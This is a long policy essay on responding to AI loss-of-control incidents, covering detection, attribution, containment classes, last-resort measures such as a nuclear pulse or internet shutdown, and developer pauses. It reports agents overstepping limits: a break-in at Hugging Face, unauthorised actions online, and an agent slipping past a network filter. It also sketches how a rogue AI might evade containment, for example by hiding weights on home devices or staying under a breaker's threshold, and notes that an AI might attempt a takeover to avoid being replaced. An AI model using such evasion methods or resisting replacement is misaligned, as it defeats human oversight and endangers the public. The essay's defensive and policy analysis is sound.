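OpenAI now has a rule that responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, this rule would have required a pause, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real. An AI can still do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. That seems reasonable for a test, which can restart the next day. In a hospital that depends on AI, a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could hurt people, so staff would need a working fallback before anyone automated the shutdown.

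### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Wrongly blaming a foreign government could do far more damage than wrongly pausing a test. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond to an attack when they didn't know who was behind it. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts.

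Each run had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

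| Suspect | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help close networks. Choosing either response would largely rule out the other, perhaps until long after the true source was known.

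A simplified example shows what a correct answer would be worth. Suppose officials see a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is. If they mobilise, the losses are $100 billion if China did it and $500 billion if the AI did. If they cooperate with China, the losses are $300 billion if China did it and $100 billion if the AI did. The expected loss is $260 billion from mobilising and $220 billion from cooperating. If officials knew who was responsible, they could keep the loss to $100 billion in either case, so knowing is worth $120 billion. If each day of waiting costs $20 billion, they should wait up to six days for a certain answer. In the Hugging Face case, finding the source took nine days, even though neither company was trying to hide it from the other.

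Some measures would help no matter who the attacker was, even if they did nothing to identify it. The players named stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. If such steps halved the daily loss in the example, officials could justify waiting twelve days.

The players thought the government lacked much of what it would need. They wanted people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, trace its origin and judge whether an attack was deliberate or an accident. Most such experts work for private companies, and the government would also need records from the owners of the affected networks. The players had no clear list of infrastructure to disconnect first and doubted the government could shut down selected machines. They also asked for secure communications,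 backup systems, a prepared channel to the Chinese government and plans for informing the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy suspicious machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the response.

Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about a real crisis, because RAND had written a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. The first turn is more informative, because experienced people wanted to do incompatible things for lack of one fact.

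### Preparing before an incident

A year before the break-in, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warned of similar weaknesses. Developers and governments did not agree on the warning signs, outsiders rarely checked developers' tests, and nobody had set clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. Their RAND report asks governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. It also recommends that

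- developers write down who must hear about a warning and when, and practise the procedure regularly,
- governments consider making companies report serious risks and incidents,
- employees have a protected way to report their concerns, and
- governments and companies share information, including about large concentrations of computing power.

The first recommendation is the most relevant to OpenAI's failure, since people inside the company knew about the agents' behaviour weeks before the leaders who needed to know. Developers could test how quickly such news travels during their unannounced shutdown drills, by having a harmless program imitate a rogue agent and timing how long it takes for word to reach someone who can stop it. A faster detector will achieve little if that step takes two days.

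*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research, concentrates on the conditions in which an AI works, because nobody can yet say which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Before deployment, an organisation should examine

- the deployment context, meaning the task and its surroundings, and whether a failure could spread to other systems,
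- the affordances, meaning everything the AI could do with the tools and resources within its reach, and
- the permissions, meaning what it is allowed to do with them, which should be the minimum the task requires.

Tight permissions make a loss of control easier to detect. An agent that schedules repairs for an electricity company, for example, needs to read a list of faults but not to change the settings of a power station. If the agent has no legitimate reason to contact the control room, a single attempt is enough to justify an alarm.

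Stix and colleagues also want threat models, emergency plans that are easy to put into action, and close monitoring by people and AI. They argue that once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, one will probably happen eventually, because every deployment is "a roll of the dice". With a 0.01% chance each time, 10,000 independent deployments would carry a 63% risk. But the conclusion holds only if the chance stays high enough. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total could never exceed 2%. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep improving safeguards, but it does not show that a loss of control is bound to happen.

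The scale from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control also comes from the playbook. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation, since people contained it within days and nobody died. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over events like this could make the public dismiss the larger danger. Graded warnings would let officials take a small incident seriously without calling it a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a series of warning levels, and the first three are normal operation, signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and isolated incidents in ordinary use. The break-in is hard to place even on this scale, since it began in a test and ended in another company's live systems.

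### Who has to be told

California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025).

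These duties would have done little for Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in would not have qualified on that ground. H.R. 9917 defines it much more broadly, but Congress has not passed the bill. Even if SB 53 had applied, a developer that discovered its role on 20 July could have waited until 4 August to report it. The state will publish summaries of incidents from January 2027, but they will omit names and appear only once a year, which is too late to warn the next victim.

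In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies at generative AI services, and China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute tests what leading models can do. Officials can use these tests to learn which models are capable of an attack, but not to identify whose agents are carrying one out.

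Governments may also need to report an incident to other countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for deciding when to do so, and stresses that governments must escalate early enough for joint containment to be useful. They may have to do this before they know the source. They could first report what has happened and ask other governments to check their own networks, without accusing anyone. A false alarm would do much less harm than a false accusation.

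Companies could find the source of an attack faster if they compared records as soon as it became known. A victim could send developers a coded fingerprint of each stolen key that doesn't reveal the key itself, and each developer would search its agents' records for matches. OpenAI's agents had obtained Hugging Face keys by 10 July, so a search on 16 July might have revealed the link four days sooner. This would work only if developers kept complete records and were willing to search them. The search would also miss an agent running on stolen or published model weights, because the original developer would have no record of what it did. Investigators would have to trace that agent through the companies whose computers and networks it was using.

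## Containing a rogue AI, up to the measures of last resort

Once investigators know which computers a rogue AI is using, responders have to stop it, remove every copy and repair the damage. Gruetzemacher calls these steps containment, threat neutralisation and recovery. Containment comes first because it limits the harm while responders search for the rest of the system.

### Cutting off what the AI depends on

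Containing an AI requires only taking away what it needs to act freely and spread, not destroying it. Gruetzemacher lists five things a rogue AI would depend on, roughly in order of how much people would suffer from losing them: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. He thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though fewer might be enough in one region. Robots and factories matter mainly for an AI that no longer relies on people to maintain its machines. Today's agents depend on data centres, networks and electricity, and people still run all of these.

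How hard it is to contain a rogue AI depends mostly on where it is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly simple to shut down a system confined to data centres. Britain's AI Security Institute did something similar on a small scale in July 2026. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, agents in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This was an easy case because the institute was running the test and knew where the agents were.

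A system that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop, and Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* that he knows of no technical measure that would guarantee a working off-switch once an AI had copied itself across household devices. However, the most capable models need far more memory than a home computer has. A rogue AI could divide its weights among many devices, but Gruetzemacher expects it would then run very slowly. This protection will weaken if developers fit dangerous abilities into smaller models.

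People could also make it harder for an AI to spread. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job sites, so that an AI could not easily rent computers or earn money. They also suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, because an accident ends once the systems involved are disconnected from one another. Stock markets halt trading, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency goes out of range, and nuclear reactors shut down in an emergency, all without waiting for a human decision. Participants in a workshop held by the American standards agency NIST warned that failures of AI agents may also develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response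 Road Map*.

A breaker must be quick to reset, so that a false alarm does little harm. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should disconnect the systems if it fails or somebody tampers with it. He thinks companies and governments could install breakers now with fairly little political resistance, since other industries already use them.

An adversarial AI could learn a breaker's threshold and stay just below it, or wait for the reset and continue. For these cases, Gruetzemacher wants a planned series of increasingly severe measures. A higher authority must approve each step, and the measure stays in force until people verify that the threat is gone. He takes the idea from Cold War strategists such as Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, who described ladders of escalation between nuclear powers. Their ladders were partly meant to signal resolve to an opponent, while his is mainly meant to keep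 the response proportionate and make clear who may order it.

Escalating one step at a time can be too slow, however. Suppose a rogue AI runs on 100 machines and the number doubles every six hours. If officials spend a day debating each of three steps, the AI will be on 1,600 machines when they take the first step and about 410,000 when they take the last. Governments should therefore decide in advance which of the less drastic steps an official on duty can order immediately.

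Responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher admits that his framework does not explain how to tell. A sensible rule would be to trip the breaker first, because that is reversible, and to reset it only after ruling out an adversary.

### Three classes of severity

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much critical infrastructure people would have to restrict. The examples below adapt his descriptions.

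| Class | Adversarial example | Accidental example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restriction, and at most one data centre affected | An agent in one data centre spreads malware, and its operator shuts it down | Agents at one firm flood a system with orders, and an automatic limit stops them |
| 1: significant restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Agents copy themselves between cloud companies, and governments close cloud regions and network links | Bidding agents drain a country's electricity reserves, and the regulator shuts down AI trading nationwide |
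| 2: widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | An AI that controls factories and robots is about to disempower humanity, and governments cut the power | Failures spread between AI systems in several countries, and governments disconnect their infrastructure from one another |

The Class 0 incident with the malware could still do great damage, because shutting down the agent does not remove the malware from other people's computers. Gruetzemacher also expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has escaped one data centre has probably spread to many places, so closing two or three is unlikely to be enough.

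He proposes moving up a class when the damage from the incident roughly exceeds the damage the stronger measures would cause. The comparison should use the damage that people can still prevent. Suppose Class 1 measures would cost $200 billion, and a rogue AI has done $50 billion of damage but will do another $1 trillion if it keeps running. An official who counted only past losses would wait, although acting immediately would save a net $800 billion.

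Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent loss of human self-rule and require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He doubts that such evidence would arrive quickly. A false alarm could be catastrophic, so automatic breakers are generally a poor choice for these measures. He makes a possible exception for an AI that has already damaged people's ability to contain it, for example by cutting leaders off from the operators of power stations. Operators might then need standing orders to shut down without further instructions. But a broken telephone link would look much the same to the operators, so such orders should require several independent signs of an attack.

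### Removing the threat before restoring service

A contained AI may still be running on isolated machines, or its files may be stored on machines that are switched off. If people restore the networks before removing it, they undo the containment, and the AI may have learned how they respond.

Suppose responders find and delete 99.9% of 100,000 copies. If the remaining 100 double every six hours once the network returns, there will be more than 100,000 again after two and a half days. A single surviving copy would take a little over four days to reach that number. Even if responders had only a one-in-a-million chance of missing each copy, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the 100,000 survived. Responders therefore also have to close the weaknesses that let the AI spread.

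An AI could also prepare for its return. In Gruetzemacher's example, it hides parts of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When governments appear to be relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the AI and starts it with a prompt written before the containment. This would be hard to stop because the program might do nothing suspicious until then. Governments could test for it by reconnecting a few isolated networks first and watching them for several weeks, though the program might wait longer.

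On 16 October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test agents. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that operators should automatically stop the agent and, in serious cases, pause work on similar ones. They should then cancel any passwords and keys the agent could have used, rebuild affected systems from verified copies and look for anything it left behind to regain access. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that before a restart they should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

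These are sound steps for a company that controls the machines. Six days after OpenAI thought it had shut down every running version of its research model, it found one more, which shows why the search matters. The practices also call for operators to preserve the model's weights as far as an investigation requires. Preserving a rogue AI's weights is risky, so investigators should keep them on storage with no network connection.

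Gruetzemacher suggests starting computers in a restricted safe mode after an incident and keeping them in it until people have checked them. If the incident was an accident, disabling whatever let the systems drive one another's behavior may be enough. If an adversarial AI was responsible, the surest method would be to leave some containment in place indefinitely or replace the networks and computers altogether. He thinks governments would probably do this only if the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

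### Recovery

During recovery, responders have to repair the harm done both by the AI and by containing it. Gruetzemacher warns that a digital disruption lasting days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on computers. The longer responders take to find hidden copies of the AI, the worse the shortages become and the stronger the pressure to reconnect too early.

A country could relieve that pressure by restoring services in stages. It could, for example, restart power stations and water pumps under manual control, then hospitals and food deliveries on separate networks, and leave general internet access and large data centres until last. People would regain most of the benefit while an AI still had few ways to spread. This is possible only if staff have practised working without AI, so preparation largely determines how long people can keep searching.

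Besides speed, Gruetzemacher asks whether a recovery keeps governments functioning and leaves humanity free to change course later. A government might use the emergency to take permanent control of every network, or one company might end up running all the rebuilt systems. Services would return in either case, but people would have lost some of the self-rule that containment was meant to protect. Emergency powers should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a legislature renews them.

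### Who could authorise measures that cross borders

Gruetzemacher writes that one of the most significant limitations of his framework is that it does not discuss international coordination. He proposes negotiating agreements in advance for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, but does not specify who would give the order.

Governments' existing powers mostly apply only within their own borders. The American bill on AI off-switches would let the government give orders to companies under American law, but Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that some AI systems run on computers outside American jurisdiction. She expects emergency shutdowns at several levels to help with some dangers but not all, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. For a similar reason, the British government has rejected calls for a national emergency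 switch, as TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports.

The United Nations Security Council has the broadest legal authority. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can call on all member states to interrupt communications if it finds a threat to peace. But any of its five permanent members can veto this, and the council might need days to agree on the facts. Governments could act more quickly by agreeing in advance that each will shut down computers on its own territory when another supplies certain evidence. No state would then have to let foreigners shut down its computers, though a government that doubted the evidence could still refuse.

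Using nuclear weapons is the most violent measure and has the simplest chain of command. An American president can order their use without anyone else's approval, but has no authority to make a foreign network company disconnect a cable. It is therefore important to know whether drastic measures taken by one state would work.

### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. He assumes that a rogue AI is already spreading around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy.

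A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. This would put 500 volts across a centimetre of metal, which can be enough to destroy small electronic components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy.

A larger bomb would not help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off at about this peak. Exploding it higher up would affect a larger area, but more weakly. Below a height of 100 km, a pulse can cover more than a million square kilometres, but its strength exceeds 75% of the peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 detonations.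 They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover before it can produce another strong pulse.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it about tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts in the one-centimetre example to roughly 50. Concrete and masonry weaken it less, but still significantly. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, while the power grid might suffer badly. An attack could therefore leave the AI's computers intact and the people around them without electricity, although the computers would also lose their outside supply.

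For the attack to make sense, four assumptions would have to hold:

- the pulse would damage enough of the electronics the AI depends on,
- the United States would have enough suitable weapons and could deliver them to the right places,
- the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting it, and
- other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

Nobody can check the first assumption without setting off a real pulse. The third would fail if the AI had shielded robots or backups, because people would have crippled their own communications when they needed them. As for the last, other governments would see American nuclear weapons destroying their infrastructure, which would look like the start of a nuclear war unless they had credible information to the contrary.

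The danger of retaliation could cancel any benefit. Suppose a rogue AI has a 30% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the attack would reduce this to 20% but add a separate 15% chance of nuclear war. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 32%, so attacking would be slightly worse than doing nothing. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold for a global attack. If people knew where the AI was, they could cut off the power there instead.

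### Shutting down the internet

An AI needs a network to copy itself between computers and coordinate the copies. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes that leading models already run in several data centres at once, so disconnecting one would not stop a model that had access to others. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the whole internet.

| Method | What it requires | How an AI might get round it |
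|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routing information that tells networks where to send data | Simultaneous control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses | Control of all 12 organisations that run the servers, nine of them based in the United States | Use numerical addresses directly, or stored copies of the directory |
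| Disconnect exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly unanimous agreement between countries | Use private cables, satellites and connections within countries |

Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the easiest target, since the three foreign organisations that help run its root servers are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are friendly to the United States. But many computers store recent answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after a shutdown. The system also exists mainly because people find names easier to use than numbers, so shutting it down would obstruct the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself.

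Redundancy also defeats the physical method, because engineers designed the internet so that data can take another path when one fails. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and large companies have private links that bypass the exchanges. Traffic is unevenly spread, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of it, but an AI could still use the remaining links.

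Slower connections would hinder copying much more than coordination. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, sending them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 22 hours at a hundredth of that speed. But a short instruction to another copy would still arrive in a fraction of a second. A partial shutdown might therefore give defenders more time if the AI had not yet spread far, but achieve little if it already had copies everywhere.

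Vermeer expects a shutdown to cause massive economic harm, because the internet supports finance, industrial controls, public safety and military communications, but doesn't put a dollar figure on it. As a rough comparison, the Spanish blackout cost about 0.1% of a year's output. If a day without the internet did the same damage worldwide, the loss would be around $120 billion, based on world output of about $120 trillion a year. That figure leaves out deaths, and the daily cost would probably rise as shops and hospitals ran out of supplies.

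Shutting down the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and organise this work offline.

### Sending AI tools against the rogue system

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into computers that the rogue AI was already using, and perhaps defending.

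Digital vermin would have to keep changing themselves to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures, which would make their behaviour hard to predict. Their makers could build in an off-switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to destroy the vermin. Without one, the makers might defeat the rogue AI and then have to get rid of the vermin. Hospitals and power companies would also suffer, because the vermin would take processing power from them as well as from the rogue AI.

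A hunter/killer AI poses the same control problem in a more severe form. Vermeer doubts that developers could make it both strong enough to win and fully subject to human control. Suppose the rogue AI has 100,000 copies and a person must spend two minutes approving each deletion. A hundred people working without a break would need 33 hours. If the copies doubled every six hours, there would be more than 30 times as many by then. Letting the hunter act without approval would remove the delay, but a mistake in its goal could then spread just as fast, and people would have given it the ability to break into almost any computer.

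Governments could give the hunter entire data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal processing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter. He rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but stresses that they are highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to remove a rogue AI that people had already contained, because the tools could not immediately cut off its power or networks. This seems the safer use, because a hunter confined to an isolated network could do less harm if it failed.

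Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by releasing the AI tools first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But the measures could interfere with one another. A hunter AI needs network connections to reach its targets, and a pulse strong enough to destroy the rogue AI's computers could also destroy the hunter's. Planners would need to decide beforehand in what order to use the measures and which connections to leave open for the hunter.

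### Whether preparation can make containment possible

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful. He thinks preparation could make regaining control possible, though extremely costly, in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible. Their views are not fully independent, since Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on his work.

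Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree less than it seems, because they consider different situations. Vermeer asks what one government could do suddenly and alone against an AI that is already everywhere. He adds that planning with other countries before a crisis could open up further options, including many simultaneous local responses. Gruetzemacher asks what people could build before an AI spreads that far. He suggests, for example, robots with a hardware check that stops them unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment under human control. He would also give large power stations physical off-switches that no program can bypass, and require two people to restart the stations.

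Such measures could help even against an AI that nobody could remove from the internet, because they would make it harder for the AI to act in the physical world. Gruetzemacher calls them politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of a switch at one power station, but not of a worldwide requirement for robots, because manufacturers in every major country would have to accept it. He acknowledges that his examples need much more technical detail, that many such measures may have limited effect unless most of the world adopts them, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

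He also expects good preparation to deter an AI from trying to take over, because the AI would be less sure of success. This could work on a system that can wait, but he notes that a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

Preparation looks most valuable in the first hours. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable computers. Suppose that period lasts 24 hours. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and a delay like that would be far too long. If shared records cut the delay to eight hours and standing orders let officials close the right data centres within another four, people would have half a day to spare. Nobody has shown that they could contain a capable AI that had already spread to millions of private computers, with or without preparation.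 Vermeer therefore considers it imperative to prevent such a crisis.

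## Getting developers to pause

Developers could make such a crisis less likely by pausing the training of more capable systems until they can control the ones they have. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said progress was too fast for safety work to keep up. Most of the work continued anyway, and a simple game helps explain why.

### Why a worried developer may continue

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below include both profits and the harm each company expects to suffer from a loss of control. The first company's payoff is listed first.

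| | Second company pauses | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First company races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the first company thinks the second will pause with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from pausing and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from racing. Pausing is better if p is above one half. At p = 0.4, pausing is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so two companies that would both prefer a joint pause may still race because each doubts that the other will pause.

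Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always 1 more than pausing. In this case a company should never pause, even if it is certain that its rival will. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in this position because none can risk slowing down alone. But only the second version of the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two versions need different remedies. In the first, each company only needs good evidence that the other is pausing, while in the second, somebody has to change the payoffs. For example, a law that penalized racing by more than 1 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did.

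A company has reason to race alone if doing so is worth more to it than the 4 it gets from a joint pause. This depends on how large and lasting the winner's advantage would be, how likely the racer is to lose control, and how much of the resulting harm it would bear. Suppose a company would gain 6 commercially by racing alone, and losing control would cost it 20. If it puts the chance of losing control at 15%, racing alone is worth 3, but if it puts the chance at 5%, racing alone is worth 5. Two companies with the same prospects could therefore choose differently just because one is more worried. Neither company's calculation includes the harm to everyone else, which could be thousands of times larger than its own loss.

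The companies' relative positions also matter. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-sided race that includes the gap in capability between the sides. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the other side rushes to catch up. The model also implies that agreement is hardest when both sides expect the winner to gain a huge advantage. That expectation could start a race even if it were false.

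### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game, this amounts to pausing alone only when it would lose little by doing so. A promise that a company would break under pressure provides little assurance, so the new policy may be more honest about what Anthropic would do. But it removes the commitment in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to compromise on safety.

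Both companies nevertheless stopped some work later in the year.

| Announced | What stopped | For how long | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on new models it planned to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Safer test environments and wider monitoring |
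| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Open-ended | Agents' unauthorised activity online | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | None announced with the decision |
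| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from data | At least six weeks, until January | No incident | Enough progress on safety and security |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also stopped running its models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI assessed each kind of work before allowing it to restart. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted.

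KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the September pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. Press Trust of India instead traces it to an agent in training that got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, so the repairs made during the first had not been enough.

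On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a release protects customers, but the developer can still use the model internally or train a successor. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, after checking 141,000 test runs, it had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations.

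OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop even when its rivals don't. In a post on 30 November, it wrote that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). But both pauses followed incidents that exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and lost business, so fixing the problems was partly in its own interest. The pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year with a rival close behind if no accident had prompted it.

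Anthropic's November delay is more encouraging because no incident forced it. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it eleven days after the company's stock market debut, when its new shareholders had an interest in speed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research runs continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

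A six-week pause would also offset only a small part of the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If it worked at double speed for 46 weeks and paused for six, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to in 92 weeks. To return to its old yearly pace, it would have to pause for half the year.

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If each model needs 60 days of work to produce its successor, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 23% and a 90-day wait by 150%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could use the previous model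 while they waited.

### What the promises require

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

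The letter is not binding. Its signatories ask for the means to slow down later, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they do not call for a stop or a pause. They can keep building faster systems in the meantime. The letter may still help in the first version of the game, because it shows each company that many people at its rivals would support a joint slowdown.

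Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

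Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). The arrangement lets outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps its other promises, but it does not oblige the company to slow down.

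Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies can do more by themselves without waiting for one, though they would need the government's help to coordinate internationally (Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026)). He is right that a company can publish its safety rules or let in auditors without an agreement. Such steps would be enough if companies raced only because they distrusted each other, but if a company gains more by racing alone than by joining a pause, they need a binding agreement or a law.

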